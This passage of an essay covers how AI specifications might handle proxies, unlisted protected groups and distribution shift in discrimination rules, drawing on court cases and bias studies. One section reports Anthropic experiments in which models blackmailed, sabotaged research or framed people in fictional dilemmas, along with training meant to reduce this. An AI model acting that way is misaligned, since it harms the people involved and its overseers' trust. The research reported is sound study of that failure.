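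Rejected applicants have a harder task because they must show that an alternative exists, usually without the employer's data, its model or the computing power to train a rival. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes training as few as seven small models to estimate the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness for a large one. If the employer's model falls well short of that trade-off, a better one should exist. Applicants would still need a sample of the employer's data and an estimate of the model's size. The researchers tested the method only on artificial data and for one measure of fairness.

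The definition of an alternative affects who wins. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and better on at least one of these, so a model that is more accurate overall but slightly less accurate for group A doesn't count. Employers can also often dispute that two models are equally good when samples are small. An accuracy of 80 percent measured on 1,000 people, for example, has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If courts adopt the Office of Legal Counsel's view that a claimant loses when an alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable, few of these searches will help claimants.

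An AI agent with access to the employer's data could carry out such a search itself. Whoever writes its instructions has to decide whether to let it pick a model because that model narrows a racial gap.

### The Montgomery County case

On 19 October 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a case that may soon affect how lawyers treat proxies for a protected trait. Parents accuse a Maryland school district of using neutral criteria to reduce the number of Asian American pupils in four selective middle school programmes.

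The district used to admit pupils on grades, teachers' recommendations and a test. In 2017, after a consultant's report on racial disparities, it began to compare each pupil's test scores with those of pupils at schools with similar levels of poverty. It also considered whether a pupil had enough equally able classmates at the local school. Asian Americans' share of invitations to one science programme fell from 45.6 to 31.5 percent, according to the Association for Education Fairness's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the parents' request for the Court to take the case.

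During the pandemic the district switched to a lottery. Pupils qualify mainly by scoring at or above the 85th percentile on a test, still measured only against pupils at similarly poor or rich schools. The parents calculate that a pupil from the richest group of schools had to reach the district's 93rd percentile in mathematics, while one from the poorest group needed only the 60th. Asian American pupils are concentrated in a few of the richer schools, and the parents call the system racial balancing "by proxy".

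The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) describes the admissions lottery as completely colour-blind. Nobody looks at a pupil's race, the draw is random, and qualified pupils who miss out get advanced classes at their local school. The board says it adopted the lottery because it couldn't safely hold the old test in person, and that the parents cite no statement by the responsible officials suggesting a racial motive. In the lottery's first year, Asian Americans' share of admissions fell at two of the schools and rose at the other two.

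A federal appeals court ruled for the board in February 2026 because Asian Americans made up a larger share of the pupils admitted than of those who applied. The same court had used this benchmark in the case about the selective Virginia high school. If a group makes up 30 percent of applicants and its share of places falls from 45 to 32 percent after a rule change, it loses more than a quarter of its places. Under the benchmark, though, it has suffered no disparate impact, so its members can't win even if they prove that officials meant to exclude them.

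Other appeals courts disagree. New York City changed a route into its selective high schools, allegedly to keep out Asian Americans, but in some years more of them got in. The appeals court let the claim go ahead because the change could still have excluded individual pupils for racial reasons. In Boston, a trial judge found that three of the seven committee members behind a new admissions plan had some racial animus, but the plan survived because the group-wide figures did not show enough impact.

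Believers in anti-classification disagree about this case. Some can say that the district did nothing wrong, because it classified pupils by their schools' poverty, not by race. Others can say that officials who choose a neutral criterion for its racial effects are classifying by race in disguise. The parents take the second view, and add that equal protection belongs to individuals, so a rejected pupil shouldn't have to show that her group as a whole did badly. Their argument is strong if the district had a racial motive, because the usual reason for banning racial classifications applies equally to officials who evade the ban.

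Someone who accepts anti-subordination would ask how the policy affects each group's social standing. A lower threshold for pupils at poor schools probably opens places to Black and Hispanic children, and on this theory it isn't wrong to want that result. But Asian Americans have their own history of legal exclusion, and a group can win many places at selective schools while people still treat it with contempt. The appeals court's benchmark measures places, so it is a poor guide to standing. If the parents won, a Black family with evidence that officials adopted a neutral rule out of racism could also sue without proving a group-wide effect.

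When the justices accepted the case, they narrowed it to whether someone challenging a neutral admissions policy must show that the targeted group suffered an impact relative to its share of the applicant pool. The civil rights group PRRAC (2026) points out that the parents could win on that point and still lose the case for lack of evidence of motive. PRRAC also worries that the justices will go further and cast doubt on neutral policies meant to increase diversity. The parents' main brief is due by 10 December 2026 and the board's by 19 January 2027, according to the Supreme Court's docket, which lists no date for oral argument.

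### A clause on proxies

A specification could deal with proxies like this:

> Do not use a fact about someone as a stand-in for a protected trait. If a criterion is likely to favour one group, ask what it is for, and suggest one that serves that purpose more directly. Do not judge people's character or ability from their name, dialect or postcode. If you can see the results for a whole pool of applicants, point out any large gap between groups.

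Under the clause, the model would ask the employer in the worked example why it prefers northerners and, if the job involves call-outs, suggest a question about travel time. The clause's third sentence protects someone who writes in African American English, but it needs an exception for jobs such as copy-editing. Even for those jobs, a writing test would be better evidence than a tweet.

Under the first sentence, the model should refuse a school official who asks for neutral criteria that will admit fewer Asian Americans, and also one who asks for neutral criteria that will admit more Black pupils. A drafter who accepts anti-subordination would probably add an exception so that the model could help the second official. If either official asks only for a way to compare pupils with others at equally poor schools, the model has no evidence of a racial motive and will probably help.

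## Deciding about groups that no list names

A rule about proxies only helps people whose trait the specification already protects. If a landlord marks down applicants who grew up in foster care, a model with a closed list usually has no grounds to object. A model with an open list or a purpose clause has to decide whether these applicants are a group that needs protection, like a religious minority, or one that doesn't, like people whose first names begin with D.

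Judges face the same decision whenever a constitution or treaty has an open list, and they have tried several ways of making it.

### How courts add to a list

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms bans discrimination "in particular" on race, national or ethnic origin, colour, religion, sex, age and disability. Judges may add "analogous" grounds, meaning traits similar to the listed ones. The first they added was citizenship. Mark Andrews, a British subject living permanently in Canada, met every requirement for practising law in British Columbia except being a citizen. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down that requirement in *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* (1989).

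They gave two reasons for treating non-citizens like the listed groups. Justice Bertha Wilson wrote that non-citizens lack political power, so politicians can easily overlook their interests. Justice Gérard La Forest agreed and added that people usually can't control their citizenship, at least for a time. Wilson also predicted that the minorities of tomorrow "will include groups not recognized as such today", as quoted in *The range of distinct and insular minorities has changed and will continue*, by the legal software company Alexi.

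Ten years later, in *Corbiere v. Canada*, the Court made people's control over a trait the main test. Members of an Indigenous band could not vote in its elections if they lived off its reserve, as more than two thirds of them did. The majority wrote that the listed traits are either immutable, like race, or "changeable only at unacceptable cost to personal identity", like religion (judgment reproduced by the Caring Society, a charity for First Nations children). The majority thought that a history of disadvantage followed from this central idea. Living off the reserve qualified because moving back would be very hard, if it was possible at all.

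The majority also held that a ground, once accepted, counts in every later case. Judges decide separately whether a particular use of it is discriminatory. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 15*, the Supreme Court has so far accepted five grounds: citizenship, marital status, sexual orientation, living off a reserve, and living outside a self-governing Indigenous community. It has rejected province of residence, occupation and marijuana use. Lower courts have generally rejected poverty and being a prisoner.

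The rejection of poverty as a protected ground is the best argument against relying on immutability. Few groups are more disadvantaged than the poor, and most poor people can't simply decide to stop being poor. The test also has trouble with traits people choose. Gibson (1991), in *Analogous Grounds of Discrimination Under the Canadian Charter*, describes a ruling that a criminal record does not count because acquiring one is "a matter of choice", and replies that religion can be a choice too. He thought courts might do better to stop comparing grounds and consider only whether the treatment was discriminatory. According to *Corbiere*, however, comparing grounds first screens out other claims, which saves judges' time and keeps the equality guarantee from becoming trivial.

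The European Court of Human Rights does much less screening at that stage. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans discrimination on a list of grounds that ends with "or other status". In *Clift v. United Kingdom* (2010), the judges applied those words to a man serving 18 years for attempted murder. Only prisoners serving 15 years or more needed a minister's approval for early release. Britain's highest court had said that sentence length was not a status, but the European judges held that a status need not be innate, and the prisoner won. In another 2010 case, they accepted that country of residence is a status, though the pensioners who relied on it lost.

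Article 14 has two other limits. It applies only to complaints about subjects the convention covers, such as liberty or family life. The government can also defend a difference in treatment with an objective and reasonable justification, and it needs much weightier reasons to distinguish by race or sex than by country of residence. A trait can therefore get weak protection, which isn't possible under Canada's test for grounds.

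South African judges presume that discrimination on a listed ground is unfair, but someone relying on an unlisted ground gets no such presumption, according to Mondaq's *The Constitutional Court and Equality*. Under *Harksen v. Lane* (1997), an unlisted ground counts only if the trait could be used to impair people's fundamental dignity or to harm them in a comparably serious way. The judges then consider whether the group has suffered in the past, what the law is for and how badly it affects people. Jeanette Harksen's husband was bankrupt, and the law let his trustee take control of her property until she proved that it was hers. She argued that this discriminated unfairly against people married to bankrupts. The court ruled against her by five votes to four, and the majority noted that solvent spouses are not a vulnerable group.

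From 1999, Canada also required claimants to show that a law harmed their essential human dignity. The Supreme Court dropped this requirement in 2008 because it was abstract and had become an extra hurdle for claimants. A model would also have trouble applying the word "dignity" unless its instructions included more concrete questions, like those the South African judges use.

### Stretching a trait that is already listed

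The Court of Justice of the European Union refuses to add grounds to the EU's employment directive. Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder who weighed about 160 kilograms, lost his job with a local council after 15 years and believed his weight was the reason. In 2014 the Court held that EU law contains no general ban on discrimination because of obesity. But it added that obesity can count as a disability, which the directive lists, if it limits someone's participation in working life over the long term.

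Strangely, this approach may protect an obese worker who struggles with his job, but probably doesn't protect one who does it perfectly well and whose manager simply dislikes fat people.

Canadian judges also sometimes prefer a listed trait when they could add a new one. Bijou Kanyinda sought asylum in Quebec in 2018 and could not get subsidised childcare while she waited for a decision, because the province excluded refugee claimants. York University's *Beyond Neutrality* (2026) explains that the first judge refused to recognise immigration status as a new ground because it wasn't immutable enough. Kanyinda won in the Supreme Court in March 2026. According to the Court's *Case in Brief* (2026), the six judges in the majority relied on the listed ground of sex, because women do more of the childcare and lose more work without help.

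A seventh judge, Malcolm Rowe, also found sex discrimination, but for different reasons. St-Hilaire (2026) notes in *Supreme Court of Canada Rules that Excluding Refugee Claimants from Subsidized Childcare* that the majority left the status of refugee claimants undecided. Chief Justice Richard Wagner would have added it to the list. Justice Suzanne Côté, the only dissenter, wrote that it "is not and cannot be recognized as a new analogous ground" (quoted in Law360 Canada, *Exclusion of refugee claimants from subsidized childcare violates women's Charter s. 15*). The judges had the same evidence, the same precedents and months to deliberate, and they still disagreed about whether the group belongs on the list.

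### Caste

Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups, found mainly in South Asia and among people whose families come from there. Indian law names caste, but American federal law does not. Dalits, whom other Hindus once treated as untouchable, still face discrimination at work. In a 2007 experiment, Thorat and Attewell answered Indian job advertisements with matched applications. The odds of a callback were about a third lower for applications with Dalit surnames than for those with high-caste surnames.

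Language models have learned some of the same attitudes. *MIT Technology Review* reported in October 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 105 sentences about jobs and personal qualities, each with a blank to fill with "Dalit" or "Brahmin" (the highest-ranking caste group). GPT-5 chose the stereotypical answer 76 percent of the time. It almost never refused to complete a sentence, while the older GPT-4o had refused 42 percent of them. This is good evidence that GPT-5 associates caste with ability and occupation, but weaker evidence of how it would rank job applicants, since that is a different task from filling in blanks.

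The same article describes a case closer to hiring. Dhiraj Singha, a Dalit sociologist, asked ChatGPT to improve the English in a fellowship application, and it also changed his surname to Sharma, which people associate with high castes. That is only one incident, but Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give broader evidence in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about events such as births and weddings in India. The proportion of high-caste people in the stories was well above their share of the population, and repeated prompts for more variety made only a limited difference.

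American lawmakers disagree about whether discrimination laws should name caste. In February 2023, Seattle became the first American city to add it to its discrimination law. California's legislature passed a similar bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October because he considered it unnecessary when state law already banned discrimination by ancestry. The state's civil rights agency had taken a similar view of existing law in 2020, when it sued the technology company Cisco on behalf of a Dalit engineer.

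Opponents of naming caste, including the Hindu American Foundation, say it singles out Hindus and South Asians and invites people to suspect them of prejudice. Supporters reply that few American managers would recognise caste discrimination from the word "ancestry". Both arguments are reasonable for a statute, but the supporters' argument is weaker for a specification, because a language model can easily connect caste with ancestry. Naming caste would still help auditors and applicants see that the rule covers it.

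Both theories can support a rule on caste, but the rules differ. Seattle's law protects people of every caste, as anti-classification requires. India's 1989 statute on abuses against the scheduled castes and tribes protects only those groups. A model following Seattle's approach would refuse to lower the rating of an applicant named Sharma, typically a Brahmin surname, to favor a Dalit applicant.

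### People who write without AI

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested whether language models prefer text that a language model wrote. They had models write their own versions of human-written product advertisements, scientific paper abstracts and film summaries. A model then chose between two items after reading a human description of one and an AI description of the other. Each pair appeared in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. The table shows how often GPT-4 and 13 human research assistants chose the item that GPT-4 had described.

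| Items | GPT-4 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

GPT-4 may have preferred the AI text because it was better, so its choices need to be compared with the humans' choices. The humans also preferred the AI text for papers and films, so quality may explain part of GPT-4's preference. Quality is a poor explanation for products, where the humans preferred the human text. But the study compared GPT-4 with only 13 people, and all the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier.

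Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found a similar preference in hiring. In their simulations of 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Simple changes that made it harder for a model to recognise its own writing reduced the bias by more than half.

People who write without AI are an odd group to protect, because they have no shared history and many could easily start using it. But some can't afford the model that the employer uses, and others object to AI on principle. An employer who tried to correct the problem by rejecting AI-written applications could also wrongly reject non-native English speakers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that software for detecting AI text wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of English test essays by non-native speakers.

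Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, argue that the problem is broader, because models learn from an internet dominated by English-speaking and Western writers and so treat the majority's way of reasoning as normal and every other way as a deviation. In their view, discrimination law can't deal with this, because a claimant has to identify a particular practice, but a model's preferences are spread over billions of parameters. They want the law to regulate how companies build models.

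Abiri and Towfigh are right about parameters, but their conclusion about discrimination law is too strong. Title VII lets a claimant challenge a whole decision process when its elements can't be separated. A developer can also find a preference with a swap test and reduce it through training without knowing which parameters produced it. Xu, Li and Jiang did not need to trace a preference to its source. Abiri and Towfigh's argument is more convincing where nobody knows which group to test for.

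### Groups that exist only in data

A model may also sort people into groups that no list names. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the University of Oxford, discusses such groups in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022). Some are easy to understand, such as dog owners or people who use a particular web browser. Others are defined by combinations of clicks, pauses and mouse movements that would mean nothing to the people in them. Discrimination law protects almost none of these groups, since most are not based on innate traits and have not been historically oppressed.

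Wachter argues that such a trait can still be immutable in practice, because people can't change something if they don't know it matters. She gives five sources of this "artificial immutability":

- Opacity: people can't find out which criterion the model used.
- Vagueness: they know the criterion but not how to meet it.
- Instability: the criterion changes before they can adapt to it.
- Involuntariness and invisibility: the model uses something they don't control or notice, such as eye movements.
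- Lack of a social concept: the group has no name or shared meaning, so its members can't recognise what they have in common.

Wachter focuses on whether people can control the criteria that decide their access to important goods. This is close to Moreau's concern with the freedom to decide how to live, but Wachter's view applies even if no one holds assumptions about the group.

Her theory explains why people could reasonably object if a bank refused them loans because of how fast they scroll, but it may also cover too much. An opaque model judges everyone by criteria they can't see, including the people it accepts, so the complaint seems to be more about secrecy than discrimination. If the bank announced that it charges fast scrollers more, they could slow down, and most of the immutability would disappear. The rule would still be silly, but because scrolling speed is irrelevant to lending.

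### A test for unlisted groups

These sources suggest four questions for a model to ask when a request would disadvantage people with a trait that its specification doesn't name.

1. Does the decision affect something important, such as a job, a home or credit? If not, the model can help. This limit resembles the one in Article 14, and it also fits Wachter's focus on important goods.
2. Does the trait bear on the decision? If it does, the model may use it to that extent. In *Andrews*, Justice William McIntyre wrote that distinctions based on a person's own merits and capacities are rarely discriminatory.
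3. Would it be hard for people to escape the trait, either because changing it would cost them too much or because they can't know that it counts? This combines *Corbiere* with Wachter's theory.
4. Do people with the trait face prejudice or exclusion in many parts of life? This comes from Wilson's reasoning in *Andrews* and from the second part of the South African test.

Supporters of both theories can accept the first two questions, although those who favor anti-subordination may still object to using a relevant trait if a less harmful criterion would work. They disagree about the other two. Under anti-classification, a trait that is irrelevant and hard to escape deserves protection whatever the group's standing, while under anti-subordination, the answer to the fourth question decides whether it does. The table applies the test to hiring.

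| Group | Relevant to the job? | Hard to escape? | Low standing? | Anti-classification | Anti-subordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with caste-marked surnames | No | Yes | Yes for Dalits, no for Brahmins | Protects both | Protects Dalits |
| People who write without AI | Rarely | Usually not, if they know it counts | Not as a group | Weak case | Weak case, unless they are mostly poor or old |
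| People with criminal records | Sometimes | Yes, though most could have avoided it | Yes | Mostly doesn't protect | Protects where the offence is irrelevant |
| Users of one phone brand | No | No, if they know it counts | No | Doesn't protect | Doesn't protect |

A surname is easier to change than a caste, and some Dalits do change their surnames. But giving up a family name to get a job is an unacceptable cost to personal identity, so the answer to the third question is still yes.

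For people who write without AI, the answer depends on whether the employer or the model caused the disadvantage. If an employer wants applicants who use AI well, the preference may be relevant to the job, and the employer can announce it. If the model favors AI text for no good reason, the error also hurts the employer, and the developer should correct it whether or not these writers count as a protected group.

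Criminal records divide the theories most sharply. Supporters of anti-classification can say that a conviction reflects what someone did as an individual, so an employer who considers it isn't judging that person by their group. Supporters of anti-subordination point out that a record can keep someone out of work and housing for decades, and that in the United States this disproportionately happens to Black men. Asking whether the record is relevant to the decision settles many cases before this disagreement arises. A bank can reject a convicted fraudster as a cashier, but a 20-year-old shoplifting conviction has little bearing on whether someone can drive a forklift.

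The European Court of Human Rights decided a case of this kind in 2000. Greece had refused to appoint Iakovos Thlimmenos as a chartered accountant because he had a criminal conviction. He was a Jehovah's Witness who had been convicted of refusing to wear a military uniform. The court held that Greece should have treated him differently from other offenders, since his conviction did not suggest dishonesty. A model that screens out everyone with a criminal record would make the same mistake.

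Ignoring criminal records altogether can also cause harm. Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws barred employers from asking about convictions on the application form. At employers that had to remove the question, the callback gap between white and Black applicants grew from 7 to 43 percent, presumably because some employers used race to guess who had a record. Anyone who wants to protect people with records to help Black applicants therefore also has to check the results by race.

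Phone brand is trivial in hiring but matters in lending. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 250,000 purchases from a German online shop that let customers pay later. Apple users defaulted less often than Android users, and the gap was about as large as the one between people at the 80th percentile of credit scores and people at the median. Phone brand is a useful predictor, mainly because it tracks income. Under a loose reading of the second question, the lender may use it, but under a stricter one the lender should ask about income directly, since owning an Android phone doesn't make a rich person a worse risk. Someone who accepts anti-subordination has a further reason to object, because lenders who use phone brand may charge poor people more.

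### Does an open rule protect everyone against everything?

Critics often complain that open lists have no clear limit. After the *Kanyinda* decision, Sun (2026) warned in *The Supreme Court may have just derailed the entire welfare system* that any marginalised group could use the ruling to demand a constitutional right to any benefit. A specification could have a similar problem if the model treated every rejected applicant as a victim of unnamed prejudice.

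Canada's record is fairly reassuring because it shows that an open list can stay short when someone applies a test to each new claim. Its Supreme Court has accepted five new grounds since 1989, and lower courts have rejected claims on behalf of nursing home residents, casual carpenters and doctors who wanted to incorporate. This doesn't fully answer Sun, whose complaint is about a case decided on a listed trait.

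Asking whether a trait is relevant rules out most of the claims that people worry about. Lazy workers, bad drivers and tenants who don't pay their rent are groups too, but employers, insurers and landlords have good reasons for treating them differently. The remaining claims mostly involve trivial traits that are irrelevant and hard to change, such as eye colour. The two theories differ here too, since brown-eyed people have a claim under anti-classification but not under anti-subordination. Protecting them barely burdens employers, who lose no good workers by ignoring eye colour. Such claims would waste a court's time, but a model only needs to check whether eye colour is relevant to the decision.

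An open rule is harder to audit, because there is always another group to check. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that standard measures often indicate unfairness in small groups when the difference is only noise. Suppose a fair employer selects 60 percent of its applicants. In a group of 20, there is about a one in eight chance that nine or fewer will be selected, which puts the group's selection-rate ratio below 0.8. An auditor who checks 100 such groups should expect about 13 false alarms. In a group of 200, the chance of a ratio that low is below one in a thousand. Ferrara proposes using different statistical tests for large and small groups, and calculating the smallest gap an auditor could detect at each group size.

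The question about disadvantage is a less reliable filter, because it works only if the model has information about a group's disadvantage. Far more has been written in English about how Indians treat Dalits than about the Osu of south-eastern Nigeria, whose ancestors were dedicated to local deities and whom some Igbo families still refuse to let their children marry. Abiri and Towfigh's account of training data suggests that a model will have the least information about groups that rarely appear in English text, and these may include some of the groups that most need an open rule. A developer can reduce this problem by asking local experts which groups to test for. Following *Corbiere*, it can then decide once that a group counts and apply that decision in every conversation, so that an Osu applicant's protection doesn't depend on whether the model links her surname to the Osu.

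## How each kind of rule carries over to unfamiliar situations

Asking local experts which groups to test for helps only in the places and uses that a developer expects. Models also end up in situations that nobody at the company expected when writing the rule. Machine learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations in a model's training and those it meets in use. For a rule on discrimination, the shift can come from a new task, a new place, or the passage of time.

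### A new task, a new place, a later date

Suppose a developer trains its model mostly on chats in which a user asks about a few job applicants. An employer then uses the model as an agent that can work through many steps by itself, with tools such as email and web search. The agent reads 600 applications for a vacancy, looks up some applicants online and invites 40 people to an interview.

The sample list clause forbids the model from treating anyone better or worse because of race when it helps decide who gets a job. That plainly covers the choice of the 40, but it less clearly covers looking up only the applicants with foreign-sounding names, because a search is not yet a decision about anyone. The sample purpose clause covers the searches more easily, since its aim is that nobody loses out because of what people assume about their group. But the agent would have to notice the problem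 midway through a long job, without being asked about fairness.

Suppose the employer is in Osaka. Buraku people descend from communities that Japan's feudal rulers treated as outcastes. They look like other Japanese people and speak the same language, so employers have identified them by address. In 1975 it emerged that large companies had been buying secret directories of Buraku neighbourhoods to screen applicants. The sample list doesn't cover this group unless someone reads "race" broadly. A purpose clause does, if the model connects a particular district with this history while reading an application. A model may fail to make that connection even if it can explain the history well when asked.

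A model can also assume that one country's social divisions apply in another. Ethnic Chinese people in Malaysia are a minority with above-average incomes, and the constitution gives a special position to the Malay majority and to the indigenous peoples of Malaysian Borneo. A model that has learned from American cases that the minority is usually the disadvantaged group may misjudge which Malaysian groups a clause about low standing covers. A list that forbids considering ethnicity avoids that mistake, but it conflicts with Malaysian law wherever the law requires an ethnic preference.

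Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and over the next few years many people with the disease lost jobs and homes. A list of protected traits written in 1980 would not have included it. "Disability" might have covered it, but the US Supreme Court did not hold that HIV infection could count as a disability until 1998. A purpose-based principle would have applied at once. But a model trained on data from 1983 would have been exposed to many false claims that the disease spread through casual contact, and it might have accepted them as a good reason for a restaurant to dismiss a cook with AIDS.

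| Change | Likely failure of a list | Likely failure of a purpose clause |
|---|---|---|
| New task | The wording doesn't clearly cover a step such as looking people up | The model applies the purpose only when a request raises fairness |
| New place | The list omits a local group | The model protects the groups it has read most about, or assumes another country's divisions |
| Later date | The list omits a newly stigmatised group | The model relies on beliefs that were common in its training data |

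The failures of a list are easier to find than those of a purpose clause, because anyone can read the list and see that the Buraku are missing. Finding the failures of a purpose clause requires testing the model on the right group. A list is also easier to repair than people tend to think. Legislatures can take decades to add a trait, but a developer can add one in the next update, and OpenAI updated its Model Spec twice between August and October 2026. However, an update won't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded and may keep using for years.

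An outdated entry on a list of protected traits usually does little harm. Few American employers now care whether an applicant has Irish ancestry, so a rule against considering it changes few hiring decisions. An outdated entry is a bigger problem on a list of groups that the model should favour, because a group that has caught up would keep an advantage it no longer needs.

Developers can offer fewer examples for unfamiliar cases, so the wording of a purpose may matter most there, as Caputo's judge relies more on values when a case is unlike the precedents. Whether models also fall back on the values in their instructions is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on how the developer trained them.

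### Training on principles and training on cases

Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) made an early attempt to compare the two kinds of rule in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They wanted to stop models from expressing such things as a wish for power or survival. One set of principles targeted five of these behaviours by name, and the other contained nine versions of "do what's best for humanity".

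They trained on a model's choices between pairs of answers, the method behind Anthropic's 2023 principles. In one comparison they kept the questions and answers the same and changed only the principles.

The specific principles did better on tests of the behaviours they named, though the gap was small for some behaviours. The general principles did worst on answers in which a model insisted on its own identity, where their accuracy in identifying the harmless answer was nearly 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the general principles did better on two broader tests that neither set targeted, which is roughly what a drafter would expect when comparing a stated purpose with a list.

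The general principles worked well only in the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, and not in one with 52 billion. That limit probably matters less now that models are far more capable. As a side effect, assistants trained on the general principles became neutral about almost everything, even though nothing in the nine sentences mentions opinions. When the researchers asked one whether it would say that a country should welcome immigrants, it replied that AI systems should not express opinions on such issues.

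Kundu and colleagues saw a "potentially huge problem" in leaving the meaning of the principle to the model. They expected the model's interpretation to vary by culture, language and era, which would make it unreliable when the place or time changed. They also said it was unclear whether their principle would reduce discrimination or perpetuate it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports much newer experiments, also from Anthropic. The researchers put models into fictional dilemmas in which the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, did one of these things in 22 percent of trials on average. The researchers then trained it further on different kinds of conversation and repeated the test. They measured the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

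| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the right action and good reasons for it | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

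The second and third rows involve the same kind of dilemma and the same kind of choice. The main difference is that the answers in the third row explain the choice by discussing ethics and values. The last row is the most striking because the model never faces a dilemma itself in those conversations. It only advises someone who does, such as a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm. A model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader audit than models trained on cases similar to the test.

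Something similar happened with Anthropic's released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its rate of blackmail fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no further training. So advice about ethics is not enough by itself, and it seems that it must also apply the principles well.

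The same study suggests that training on chats may not fully carry over to agents. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour used chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers think this left a gap, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the existing chats, behaviour in the dilemmas improved slightly faster, even though the tools were never useful for the request. A developer that expects employers to build hiring agents could make the same changes to its training on discrimination with little extra work.

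Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues describe the methods that worked best on one family of tests, while Lindsey describes how such training often turns out. Lindsey's account gives drafters reason not to assume that a well-explained principle will carry over to hiring in Osaka.

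But narrow training sometimes carries over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents aimed directly at public benchmarks, but their best methods also worked on a benchmark they hadn't seen, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Scoring applicants differently by race is also a measurable failure, so training against it may carry over better than the results on blackmail suggest.

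This evidence supports explaining the rule to the model, whether the rule is a list or a purpose clause. *Teaching Claude Why* compares giving reasons with leaving them out, and a developer can do either with both kinds of rule. It can explain why race on a list includes hairstyles and why disabled people may get extra help. It can also train a model on a purpose clause by showing it hundreds of correct rankings without explanation. A purpose clause has a small advantage because its text already contains part of the explanation.

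Blackmail also differs from most discrimination by models in that a model that blackmails an engineer takes a conspicuous step and often writes out its reasons. But a model may rate women slightly higher than men without ever considering whether it is discriminating. Better ethical reasoning may not help much, because the model could explain very well why this is wrong and still do it.

### When instructions stop working in hiring

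The best evidence about discrimination itself comes from instructions that people add to a request, not from training. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, ranging from mortgages and parole to going on a date. A yes was always good for the person. They then created 9,450 versions by filling in nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, and recorded how likely Claude 2.0 was to answer yes to each.

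Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and it disfavoured people over 60. The differences by race and for non-binary people were smaller when a name signalled the trait than when the text stated it. In these simple cases, two kinds of added instruction removed most of the differences. One was a statement that discrimination is illegal, and the other was a request to think about how to avoid discrimination before deciding. The first resembles a list that refers to the law, and the second is closer to a purpose-based principle, though it doesn't define discrimination.

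Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions would survive a move to something more like a real vacancy. They used real résumés from people in information technology and changed the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt told the model to screen candidates and included one of four instructions against bias:

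- a short reminder of discrimination law
- a longer warning about legal consequences, taken from the earlier study
- an instruction to check for hidden assumptions
- a detailed statement of the principles of fair hiring.

With only this information, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added details that an employer would normally supply, such as the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from the careers page of Meta or General Motors. In some versions, they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent between groups in models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men.

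These gaps appeared even though race and sex are on almost every list of protected traits and the instructions told the models not to discriminate. A model may not reliably follow a rule against discriminating on a listed trait when the task changes, so drafters can't assume that a list will fail only where it omits something.

The reason the extra details mattered is less clear. Careers pages often praise diversity, and a model might take that as a hint about whom to invite. But telling the model to be more selective, which has nothing to do with diversity, could also produce a gap. The researchers found that particular combinations of details could change or enlarge the bias unpredictably, so a developer would struggle to fix it by testing one more wording.

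The results don't show whether a legal reminder or a statement of principles holds up better. The main figures average over the four instructions, and all four were given in the prompt, with no change to the model's training. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the 12 percent figure may not hold for current ones. In 2026, Gao, Jiang and Yan found preferences in the same direction in many newer models, but these preferences were mostly much smaller.

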